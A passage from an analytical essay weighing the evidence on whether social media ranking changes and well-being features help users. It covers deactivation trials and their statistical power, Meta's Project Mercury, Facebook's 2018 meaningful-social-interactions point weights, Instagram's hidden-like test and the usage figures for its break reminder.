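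The hardest problem is that participants know whether they have left Facebook. They may report feeling better because they expected a break to help, or because they guessed that the researchers hoped to hear it. The control group also took a week off, which made the two groups' experiences more similar, and earlier research suggests that participants rarely adjust their answers to please researchers. But participants may still expect more from six weeks away than from one, and the six-week group could also earn $125 more. Allcott and colleagues say they can't rule out that knowing about the experiment influenced the answers.

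Even with these problems, the experiment is much better evidence than a comparison of heavy and light users. The researchers made such comparisons with the same data, including some that followed the same people over time. The results differed unpredictably from those of the experiment and were sometimes in the opposite direction.

### Why smaller trials disagree

The seven earlier trials range from a gain of 0.02 standard deviations, in a study of 151 people, to a gain of 0.47 in a study of 140. Both tested a single week of abstinence. Sample size probably accounts for much of the spread. For a trial with two equal groups, the standard formula is:

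n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the 0.84 to the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the 2 accounts for random variation in both groups. The numerator is 15.68. Detecting an effect of 0.06, about the size of the Facebook result, requires 15.68 / 0.0036, or about 4,360 people per group. Detecting an effect one-third as large, 0.02, requires 15.68 / 0.0004, or 39,200 per group, which is nine times as many. Measuring everyone's mood beforehand somewhat reduces the number of people needed, and dropouts increase it.

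The formula also works in reverse, giving the smallest effect that a trial of a given size can reliably detect.

| People per group | Smallest effect reliably detected (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 70 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.18 |
| 4,360 | 0.06 |
| 39,200 | 0.02 |

With 70 people in each group, an estimated effect has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.06, a trial of that size can only produce a significant result by overestimating the effect more than fivefold. If journals prefer significant results, most of the small trials they publish will be ones that overestimated the effect.

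*Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials and found that limiting or giving up social media reduced depressive symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.41. That is about six times the effect of leaving Facebook on reported depression in the 2020 experiment. There is reason to be careful with this pooled result. The ten trials had 1,491 participants in total, an average of about 150 each, and although the paper adjusted for publication bias, such adjustments are imprecise with only ten trials. The trials may also have tested something stronger, since cutting down on all social media leaves fewer substitutes than giving up one app. The effects varied considerably from trial to trial, so there may be no single true effect.

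Other trials have found no significant benefit. *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem* describes an experiment in which young adults who were heavy social media users reduced their use. They showed no significant improvement in self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep or emotional well-being compared with people who carried on as usual. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) describes the research on short breaks from social media as mixed.

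*Deactivation Experiment*, a page from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, summarises a study of WhatsApp in Brazil before the 2022 election. Participants who cut down on the app's multimedia content remembered fewer false rumours, but their well-being didn't change significantly. WhatsApp is mainly a messaging app, so these results provide little evidence about ranked feeds.

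A trial that finds "no effect" has usually shown only that the effect is not large. How large an effect it can rule out depends on its margin of error. Suppose researchers put 500 people in each group and measure a difference of zero. The margin of error is about plus or minus 0.12 standard deviations, so the true effect could be a benefit twice as large as that of leaving Facebook, or an equally large harm. With 39,200 people in each group, the margin would shrink to 0.014, and a result of zero would be good evidence against an effect as small as 0.02.

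CSMaP also describes plans for a much larger trial, in which people in 23 countries would reduce their social media use for two weeks. With the projected 8,000 participants split into two equal groups, the trial could detect an overall effect of about 0.06. But each country would have only about 350 participants, enough to detect an effect of 0.30 within that country, so the trial could easily miss modest differences between countries.

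Researchers have begun to use the same method on AI products. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a team recruited 625 people and paid one group $80 to stop using AI, which covers two weeks at the study's rate of $40 a week. The control group received one day's pay at that rate. The team chose the sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, five times the Facebook effect, so the trial could easily miss a change in loneliness as small as the Facebook effect.

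### Project Mercury

Meta had been planning its own deactivation study before the 2020 election experiment. *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other platforms, brought the study to light by quoting the company's internal documents. The plaintiffs chose the quotations to support their case, and The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* noted that the documents themselves were still not public by late November 2025.

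According to the plaintiffs, Meta designed the study in late 2019 under the code name Project Mercury. The company planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who carried on as normal. The survey company Nielsen would help measure well-being, polarisation, news consumption and daily social contact, using surveys, the platforms' own logs and data from participants' phones. Staff thought the design was much better than that of outside research.

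Meta then ran a pilot in which people who stayed off Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs date the internal slides with these results to September 2020.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. The plaintiffs say that Meta stopped the project because the results were unwelcome, and that it dismissed them as a product of the "existing media narrative around the company". They quote a message in which Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, questioned whether media coverage could explain the whole effect. Another employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". A third worried that if Meta kept bad results private and they leaked, the company would look like the tobacco firms that hid what they knew about cigarettes.

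Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the pilot was the first stage of a study designed to overcome "expectation effects", the influence of people's beliefs on how they feel. Legal Reader quotes his statement that it failed to do so, "and that is the reason this study did not continue." Stone also argued that the pilot found only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. Morris's *Allegations against Meta* quotes him as saying that this "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform".

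Stone's objection is serious and applies to every deactivation study. But even if the benefit was concentrated among people who thought Facebook was bad for them, that wouldn't show they imagined the benefit, since they may have known from experience that Facebook was harming them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask some participants to give up a different app that they also believed was harmful, or could measure something expectations are less likely to affect, such as sleep recorded by a device. If expectations were the problem, that was a reason to improve the study, but not to keep the pilot's results private.

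The 2020 election experiment makes the pilot's findings more believable, because it also found that people felt better after leaving. It began in the same month as the date on the pilot's slides, and Meta helped run it but couldn't block publication. It also provides weak evidence against the idea that people felt better only because they expected to. The benefit of leaving Instagram was largest among young women, and the experiment took place a year before leaked Meta research made Instagram's effect on teenage girls a major news story. However, concerns about young women and Instagram already existed.

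The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to the Senate. In December 2020, senators asked whether Facebook could determine if increased use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and the company answered "No" to both questions. The pilot only weakly supports this accusation, because the plaintiffs' account of it doesn't show that any teenage girls took part. The plaintiffs also cite other internal research, including a 2019 finding that young people blamed Instagram for increased anxiety and depression, which is closer to what the senators asked.

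Without the data, nobody outside the case can tell how many people took part in the pilot, how much better they felt, what Meta had told them beforehand, or whether the improvement depended on their beliefs. A one-week pilot also can't show what would have happened over the planned month. In a related case brought by 29 states, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) rejected Meta's attempt to keep material cited in the order sealed as confidential or proprietary. The order left disputed facts for trial and did not rule on whether the pilot was sound.

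### From leaving a platform to changing it

It is tempting to treat the effect of leaving as the most that any improvement to the feed could achieve. If removing Facebook altogether improves people's mood by only 0.06 standard deviations, a better ranking would surely do less. But leaving takes away what is good about a platform along with what is bad, and people fill the time with something else:

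effect of leaving = harm avoided − benefit lost + effect of whatever replaces it

Suppose that quarrelsome posts lower a user's mood by 0.10 and news from friends raises it by 0.04, and that the user replaces Facebook with something neutral. Leaving then improves the user's mood by 0.06. A new ranking that removed the quarrelsome posts but kept the news from friends would improve it by 0.10, and one that also showed more news from friends could improve it further. A trial in which leaving has no effect doesn't show that a platform is harmless, because large harms and large benefits may be cancelling out. Leaving will also appear to have no effect if people switch to an app that is just as bad for them.

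People could feel better after leaving a platform for reasons other than its ranking, such as no longer getting notifications or seeing other people's holidays, which a chronological feed would also show. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's spread from one American college to the next in 2004 and 2005, and estimated that access worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, as Allcott and colleagues report. Facebook had no news feed then, so a recommender can't have been the cause. Some of the harm may come from having everyone's social life on display, and re-ranking might do little about that.

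As the campus experiment suggested, one person's departure also can't show what would happen if everyone left, or if everyone's feed changed.

The deactivation results still help in judging claims about ranking changes. Allcott and colleagues found that five extra weeks without Facebook improved users' mood by 0.06 standard deviations. Most ranking changes affect only a small part of what people see, so a firm's claim that one of them improved mood by the same amount is possible but needs strong evidence. An improvement of 0.02 is easier to believe but much harder to detect. If a firm tests such a change on 4,360 people per group, it has only about a 15% chance of a statistically significant result, so it would probably find "no effect" even if the change had worked.

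## Did Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" change help its users?

Facebook's 2018 change is probably the best-documented attempt to improve users' lives through ranking. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to Congress and the US securities regulator, and journalists obtained copies. The documents include the points Facebook gave to each kind of interaction, staff research on the change's effects, and arguments over how to fix the formula. The change got people to interact more than they otherwise would have. Nobody has published a measurement of whether it made them feel better, and the closest evidence, a series of company surveys, is discouraging.

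### Does active use make people feel better?

In December 2017, Ginsberg and Burke argued that passive reading is linked to feeling worse and active exchange to feeling better. Their evidence was a mixture of surveys and small experiments. Besides the studies described earlier, they cited a finding that people who clicked on about four times as many links as average reported worse mental health. They acknowledged that the causes were unclear. Reading flattering accounts of other people's lives might lead people to compare themselves with others, or time online might replace time with friends.

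They also cited two experiments from Cornell University. In one, stressed students who scrolled through their own Facebook profiles for five minutes felt more self-affirmed than students who looked at a stranger's profile. In the other, students who had just received bad feedback on a test were twice as likely as unstressed students to choose Facebook from a list of websites. The first experiment doesn't fit the theory well, because scrolling through a profile is passive, and it suggests that what people look at matters too. The second shows that stressed students expected Facebook to help, but it doesn't show whether Facebook did help them.

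Later research has given little support to the simple distinction between active and passive use. *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being* (Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens, 2022) reviewed 40 survey studies and found that most did not support the predicted links. Researchers had also defined the two kinds of use in dozens of ways. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week. After passive use, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse, and the rest felt no different.

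These studies are correlational, so they can't rule out that active use helps some people. Mood may also drive use. *These Researchers Are Trying to Keep Facebook Users From Feeling Depressed* (Abril, 2019) describes a Facebook study that found people turned to the site when they were already lonely. "Active use" is also a broad category that includes both messages of condolence and insults.

### How Facebook scored an interaction

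Facebook built its new metric in little more than a month, according to an internal note quoted in Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. To set the points for each type of interaction, staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared.

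Staff also analysed experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The points therefore reflected what encouraged people to post as well as what they said they valued. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out that the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

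| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz, gives the same values except for event invitations. A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words), so "You have no idea what you're talking about" would get the full 30 points and "Congratulations!" would not. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the two people were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

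The points measured how much interaction the feed produced. To see what they reward, suppose Facebook used them as the weights in its ranking formula and applied the formula to a friend's baby photo and another friend's post complaining about immigrants.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reaction | Chance of a long comment | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby photo | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
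| Complaint | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 2.35 |

The complaint scores almost three times as high as the photo, even though the viewer is six times as likely to like the photo. Long comments supply 1.8 of the complaint's 2.35 points, and the scoring did not take into account whether an exchange was friendly or a family row. If the complaint came from a stranger, the closeness adjustment would cut its score to about 0.7, below the photo's. If it came from a member of the same group, it would score 1.2, still above the photo. Between friends, the adjustment does not reduce the score in this example.

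### What happened after the launch

The evidence on the change's effects comes from several kinds of study, but none of the reported results cover users' mood, loneliness or life satisfaction.

| Evidence | Design | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests, August 2018 | Internal product tests | Time spent, comments, daily users |
| Company surveys, summer 2018 | Repeated surveys, with no reported comparison group | Users' opinions of their feeds |
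| Staff memos on outrage and reshares | Analyses of posts, comments and clicks | Clicks, misinformation, toxicity |
| Staff report on political parties, April 2019 | Accounts from party staff | Parties' descriptions of their own posts |
| Outside tracking data, March 2019 | Comparison with earlier years | Likes, comments, shares, reactions |
| Academic study of American news sharing, 2017 to 2019 | Comparison before and after the change | Reliability and divisiveness of news |

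Some of the staff documents deserve less weight than others. A former employee interviewed for Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* warned that many are casual posts by people who had no part in the decisions, and that redacted names make it hard to tell which to trust. Analyses by Facebook's data scientists are more credible than the comments underneath them, though the published accounts usually leave out sample sizes and margins of error.

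The change worked commercially. Hagey and Horwitz report that in the August 2018 tests it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users.

Its effect on time spent is less clear. The January ranking change can't have caused the best-known drop, a fall of 50 million hours a day that Facebook (2018) announced with its annual results. That fall came in the last quarter of 2017, after Facebook had begun showing fewer viral videos. It was about 5% of all time on the site, according to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time On Facebook And Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018), or roughly two minutes a day per daily user.

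Accounts differ on how the January change affected time spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, while Metz quotes an internal note from November 2019 that listed time spent looking at News Feed among the measures that rose. These could both be true if people spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook. Neither account shows whether people's time was better spent.

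In summer 2018, data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. These surveys are the closest evidence to users' own judgment of the change. According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, as the company had hoped, but Hagey and Horwitz report that the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit. The surveys had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of the ranking from other things that changed people's view of Facebook that year, including the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal in March.

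An earlier test had already given reason to doubt that showing people more posts from friends would bring friends closer. In October 2017, Facebook split the feed in six countries into one for friends and family and another for pages, such as those of publishers and businesses. In surveys, people were less satisfied with the posts they saw, and the split "didn't actually help them connect more with friends and family", according to Facebook's *Ending the Explore Feed Test* (2018). The company argued that the January change was a better response to people who wanted more from friends. That change was milder, so the test result may not apply to it, but the test gave direct evidence about something the well-being argument assumed.

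In April 2018, Facebook staff found that relying on the new metric was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, so they relied on it less and recommended more videos. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it combined the metric with "appropriate amounts of video", according to the note that Metz quotes. The change was supposed to reduce passive video watching for users' own good. The note gives user numbers as the reason for bringing some of it back and doesn't mention whether people in India were happier watching videos.

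### How publishers and parties adapted

A ranking change also alters what people post, because anyone who wants an audience learns what the new formula favours. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while self-care articles and animal stories did poorly. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

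BuzzFeed had an obvious interest in the matter, since its traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, according to Comscore data cited by Hagey and Horwitz. But when a Facebook researcher looked into the complaint in November 2018, they found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The same pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and sites. This helps explain why a publisher would think provocation was rewarded, though it doesn't prove that angry comments caused the clicks, since a provocative story attracts both.

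Political parties described similar pressure. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These were the parties' own accounts, and they may have blamed the algorithm to excuse their own negative campaigning. Still, parties in several countries described the same incentive, which is the one the points would create.

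Other evidence from Spain is weaker. Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about political and social debate rose by 43% over 15 months, according to research by the firm Constella Intelligence. But that period began before the ranking change, during the autumn 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, and those clashes could explain much of the rise.

Facebook's researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". This describes what people reshared, so it can't by itself show how much more of this material users saw after January 2018. Outside data have a related problem. NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, found that engagement in early 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018 and that "angry" was the top reaction to political posts. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019), which reported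 the data, noted that the same content might have risen without any boost from the algorithm.

The most careful outside evidence comes from *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, by Shaw, an economist at the London School of Economics. The paper uses Meta's data on how Americans of different political leanings engaged with news articles from 2017 to 2019. It estimates how much the update increased homophily, the tendency for people to see posts from others like themselves, and how news engagement then changed. The gap in engagement between unreliable and reliable news had been stable for months, then jumped when the update arrived. For every 1% increase in homophily, the gap grew by 0.41%. Among the articles they saw, people also became more likely to engage with those that matched their politics than with those that didn't.

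A sudden change at the time of the update is much better evidence than a rise over a year. But Shaw has to assume that the update affected news only by making networks more alike, and it also gave comments more weight. The study also measures what people engaged with rather than how they felt, and people may read worse news without feeling worse.

The change may also have affected political parties unevenly. By the first half of 2019, shares of posts by local Republican parties in the United States had doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The researchers said ranking changes could be responsible but that it was difficult to know.

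### Facebook's defence

Facebook says that it made the change to help users. A spokesperson told Fox Business, in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, that the goal was to improve people's experience by favouring posts that start conversations between family and friends, and that research shows such engagement is better for people's well-being than the alternative. In an October 2021 note, *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg denied that the company put profit before well-being. As evidence, he said that Facebook had made the change knowing that people would spend less time on the site.

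Facebook also defends how it made the change. A spokeswoman told Metz that it was not a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares already counted towards ranking, and that the company had run three tests on some users before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook has a team to track down and reduce such abuse.

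Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions", citing research that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Zuckerberg said polarisation had risen in the United States but had stayed flat or fallen in many countries where people use social media just as heavily.

The last argument is a good reply to people who blame Facebook for polarisation in general. But Facebook's own researchers had made a narrower claim, that the formula rewarded anger and pushed publishers and parties towards it. That could be true even though partisanship had been rising for a long time. The well-being research that the company cites didn't test the new ranking.

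The documents also describe a second motive, which was to keep people using Facebook. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Gizmodo reported that Haugen's lawyers told the securities regulator that Zuckerberg had misled investors about the change. But Zuckerberg had said in January 2018 that it should be good for the business in the long run. The company could sincerely have wanted both to help users and to keep them, as long as the two aims didn't conflict.

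### The corrections

One part of Facebook's 2018 ranking formula, "downstream MSI" (for meaningful social interactions), moved a post up a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, false content spread less when Facebook reduced this term for civic and health posts, and the company made that change in spring 2020.

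Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the fix to other posts. Facebook had introduced the MSI metric as a way to improve users' well-being, but according to Stepanov's April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea and would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal post, describes a month-long test planned for most of the countries that staff considered at highest risk of violence, excluding the United States. Three per cent of users would get one of three changes: a measure to slow fast-moving reshares, a demotion for posts far from their source, or the removal of the downstream term for all content. Another 1% would serve as the control group. Staff planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation, "essential content", meaningful interactions and sessions.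 The plan doesn't include asking users how they felt. The post mentions "proven effects" of all three changes on misinformation but gives no figures.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reports that Facebook took longer to fix the weight it gave the angry reaction. Facebook had counted every reaction emoji as five likes since 2017, before the January change, and cut the weight to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, but managers rejected a proposal to treat anger differently from other emotions. In 2020, after research found that users disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes and then, in September, cut the weight of the angry reaction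 to zero.

Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and that their level of activity didn't change. This is the clearest measured success among the corrections, though Merrill and Oremus don't give the sizes of the reductions, and Facebook adjusted other weights at about the same time. It also suggests that Facebook could make the feed less angry without losing engagement.

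The "angry" emoji was probably never the main problem. People clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at five points each, the angry reactions were worth only about 3% as much as the likes. In the invented example, setting "angry" to zero points cuts the complaint's score from 2.35 to 1.85. The complaint still ranks well above the baby photo because most of its points come from long comments.

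Facebook also made more use of surveys. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) describes asking people which friends they most wanted to hear from, and Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) argues that surveys give a fuller picture of what people value than engagement does. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Both the surveys and the tests move away from the assumption behind the 2018 points, that a long comment signals a worthwhile post.

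### What would settle the question

Facebook tested the first step of its reasoning and found that the new ranking increased interaction. It is unknown whether the extra interaction resembled the exchanges between close friends in Facebook's research, and the evidence on outrage suggests that some of it did not. No published experiment has compared the well-being of people with the new ranking and people with the old one. The three tests before launch could have done so, but Facebook hasn't said what they measured. The 2018 deactivation study can't show which ranking was better, because everyone who stayed on Facebook had the new one.

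Some of the missing evidence may already exist. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists for publication an internal file called "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout", described as part of an internal experiment on users' overall response after Facebook adjusted the metric in mid-2018. If the survey asked about mood or loneliness, and the holdout group kept the ranking from before January, its results would be the closest thing to a direct test of whether the change helped users. Comparing a sample of comments from both groups would also show whether the ranking had encouraged friendly contact between people who were close.

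Even a good holdout would miss the effects of publishers, parties and friends adapting their posts to the new ranking. Comparing whole regions would capture some of these effects, but national publishers and parties would still write for both rankings at once.

Cost was not much of an obstacle. Just to help set the points, Facebook surveyed almost as many people as it would have needed in a simple holdout to detect an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations.

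## Did hidden like counts, break reminders and time limits help?

Hidden like counts, break reminders and daily time limits change features around the feed without changing its ranking. They matter here because Instagram and TikTok measured their effects, and leaks and lawsuits have made some of the numbers public. Instagram tested hidden likes by asking people with the old and new versions how they felt. Nobody has published a test of this kind for Facebook's 2018 ranking change.

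### Project Daisy

Project Daisy was Instagram's plan to hide like counts. In the version Instagram tested, people could see how many likes their own posts received but not how many other people's posts received. Staff had some reason to expect a benefit, because in earlier research 37% of teenagers said they had abandoned a post before sharing it partly because it wouldn't get enough likes or comments.

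*Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center and Public Interest Tech Lab, sets out the results from the documents that Frances Haugen disclosed. Instagram gave the change to 12% of its monthly users for six weeks, from mid-November to Christmas 2019. The documents call this a "network test", a term that usually means assigning clusters of connected users together. If Instagram did that, the test could pick up some of the social effects that an ordinary A/B test misses.

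| Change in use | All users | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | −0.09% (± 0.07) | +0.02% (± 0.16) |
| Time on the app | −0.29% (± 0.24) | −0.19% (± 0.49) |
| Likes | −1.16% (± 0.32) | −1.04% (± 0.40) |
| Comments | −2.13% (± 0.70) | −2.67% (± 1.03) |

The change reduced Instagram's revenue by 1.0%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. It didn't noticeably encourage people to share, since the number of people posting stayed the same to within about a third of a percent.

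Instagram also surveyed users before the change and in its third and seventh weeks. These are the average answers from younger users in the seventh week, with about 2,700 people in each group.

| Question | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How meaningful was your time on Instagram? | 3.21 | 3.16 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes you got? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
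| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Would hiding other people's counts make Instagram better for you? | 3.12 | 3.30 |

The last four differences are statistically significant, and each is about 0.14 standard deviations. Young people who couldn't see the counts cared less about likes and compared themselves with others less often, as the designers wanted, but they didn't feel any better when looking at their feeds. Older users showed smaller changes of the same kind. In the third week they felt very slightly worse than the comparison group, but that difference was gone by the seventh week.

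The *Case Study* concludes in its summary that Daisy had positive effects on teenagers' well-being. Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021), in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*, quote a slide that staff presented to Mark Zuckerberg in 2020: "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures". The survey figures support the slide. The positive effects appear to come from questions like the last one in the table, which asks what people thought of the feature, not how they felt. Those opinions are still some evidence under the standard of considered interests, because people who had used hidden counts liked the idea more than people who had only imagined it.

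The slide also doesn't rule out a small improvement in mood from Daisy. With 2,700 people in each group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only effects of about 0.08 standard deviations or more. Quitting Facebook improved people's mood by 0.06 standard deviations, so a benefit from hiding like counts could easily have been too small for this survey to find. Instagram had tens of millions of people in the test and could have surveyed far more of them. A larger company survey in spring 2020 found that Daisy had reduced negative social comparison (feeling worse about oneself after seeing other people's posts) by 2% overall.

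### Why hidden likes became an option

The research team tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram but admitted that the findings didn't strongly support doing so, and called the case for it "a judgment call". They cited enthusiastic responses from policy makers, journalists and academics in its favour. According to Wells and colleagues, executives made a similar argument to Zuckerberg, writing that press and parents would take a launch as "a strong positive indication that Instagram cares about its users".

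The team advised against launching hidden like counts on Facebook. A smaller Facebook test in Australia had eased teenagers' worries about being judged, much as on Instagram, but likes were "not a top concern for people" on Facebook as a whole, and teenagers made up only about 5% of its users. The *Case Study* reasonably objects that an average across all ages can hide a benefit to the people a feature was meant for.

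Instagram had planned to launch hidden like counts in March 2020 but missed the date. In a later internal document, the company weighed launching with some adjustments against blocking the launch for missing commercial targets, including revenue. By April 2021 it was instead testing an option to hide counts. Adam Mosseri explained that some people had found hidden counts helpful while others still wanted to see the counts "to track what's popular" (Fortune, 2021). When the option launched that May, he told reporters that hiding counts had changed how people felt much less than the company had expected (Platformer).

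The option to hide like counts differs from what Instagram tested. In the test, a teenager whose post got few likes knew that others in the test couldn't see the count, which one participant called "pretty lit". With the option, hiding other people's counts doesn't provide that relief, because friends who keep the default setting can still see the likes on the user's own posts. To prevent that, the user has to hide the count on the post itself.

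Ben Grosser, an artist who makes browser extensions that hide social media metrics, complained in *Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt* that hiding the like count on your own posts took three extra taps per post, and that hiding everyone else's counts took six. He also argued that the company had designed the test to find nothing. People could still see their own likes, and follower, view and comment counts remained visible as possible substitutes.

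Grosser's complaint about taps applies to the option to hide like counts, not to the 2019 test, in which nobody had to find a setting. His point about the other metrics is stronger. Daisy tested removing only one of many metrics, so it can't show what removing all of them would do. Grosser reports that users of his own tools feel less anxious and less compulsive, but those users went looking for a way to hide metrics, and he had no randomly chosen comparison group.

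### Instagram's break reminder

Most of what is known about the use of Instagram's break reminder, Take a Break, comes from testimony and documents in the August 2026 trial of a lawsuit by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey against Meta. Meta settled during the trial (Martínez, *Former Meta employee on company's settlement*, 27 August 2026), so there was no verdict on the evidence.

At launch, users had to turn the reminder on in their settings and choose a time, according to Digital Trends' *Instagram's Take a Break feature will nudge teens to spend less time*. Mosseri wrote that Instagram would also send teenagers notifications suggesting they turn it on. The figures that emerged in court don't necessarily contradict his claim that more than 90% of teenagers who set reminders kept them on, because they count different things.

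| Figure | Who it counts | Out of whom |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | Those who kept the reminder on | Teenagers who had set it, in early tests |
| 1.8% | Those who used the feature | Teenagers on Instagram |
| About 0.2% | Those who took up tools against excessive use | Teenagers on Instagram in a given week |
| Less than 0.165% | Those who turned the reminder on and then took the break | Teenagers on Instagram |

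The 1.8% comes from an internal document that the states' lawyers showed in court, reported in NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). The two lower figures come from the testimony of George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023, reported in Stanciuc (2026), *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*. The 0.2% is the least clear, because Stanciuc also gives it as a later review's estimate of the share of teenagers who turned the reminder on and took the break. The most natural reading is that about 1.8% of teenagers used the reminder and about a tenth of those stopped scrolling when it appeared, though the figures may come from different months.

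Multiplying adoption by retention gives the share of all teenagers who ended up with a reminder:

1.8% × 90% = 1.62%

Out of 100,000 teenagers, 1,800 would turn the break reminder on, 1,620 would keep it on, and between 165 and 200 would take the break. If the 1.8% already excludes teenagers who had turned the reminder off again, then 1,800 would keep it on. Either way, more than 98% of teenagers had no reminder. Raising the 90% retention rate in Mosseri's post to 100% would have added only 180 teenagers to the 1,620, while doubling adoption would have added another 1,620.

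Meta's lawyers replied that even these fractions represent hundreds of thousands of teenagers, according to Android Authority's *Apps may keep giving us tools to break our addiction to them* (2026). They may well be right, since 0.2% of 100 million is 200,000. That is a fair reason to build the feature, but it doesn't justify announcing the retention rate without the adoption rate. Mosseri agreed in court that parents had no way of knowing that only 1% or 2% of teenagers would use the reminder, and that Meta had never disclosed the figure.

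### The rejected default

Volichenko's team had proposed turning the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers, and management refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he testified, referring to how long and how often people use Meta's products (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, an AFP report published by SBS, says instead that the rejected proposal was for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night and had an adoption rate of 8.7%. The team may have proposed both.

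Volichenko said staff feared a default would cause large falls in use, which managers would have to explain to their superiors. He is a former employee who left partly because he felt the company didn't share his values, and the staff's fear doesn't show how much use would actually have fallen. But if his account is accurate, the managers who rejected the default expected it to change behaviour much more than the optional version had.

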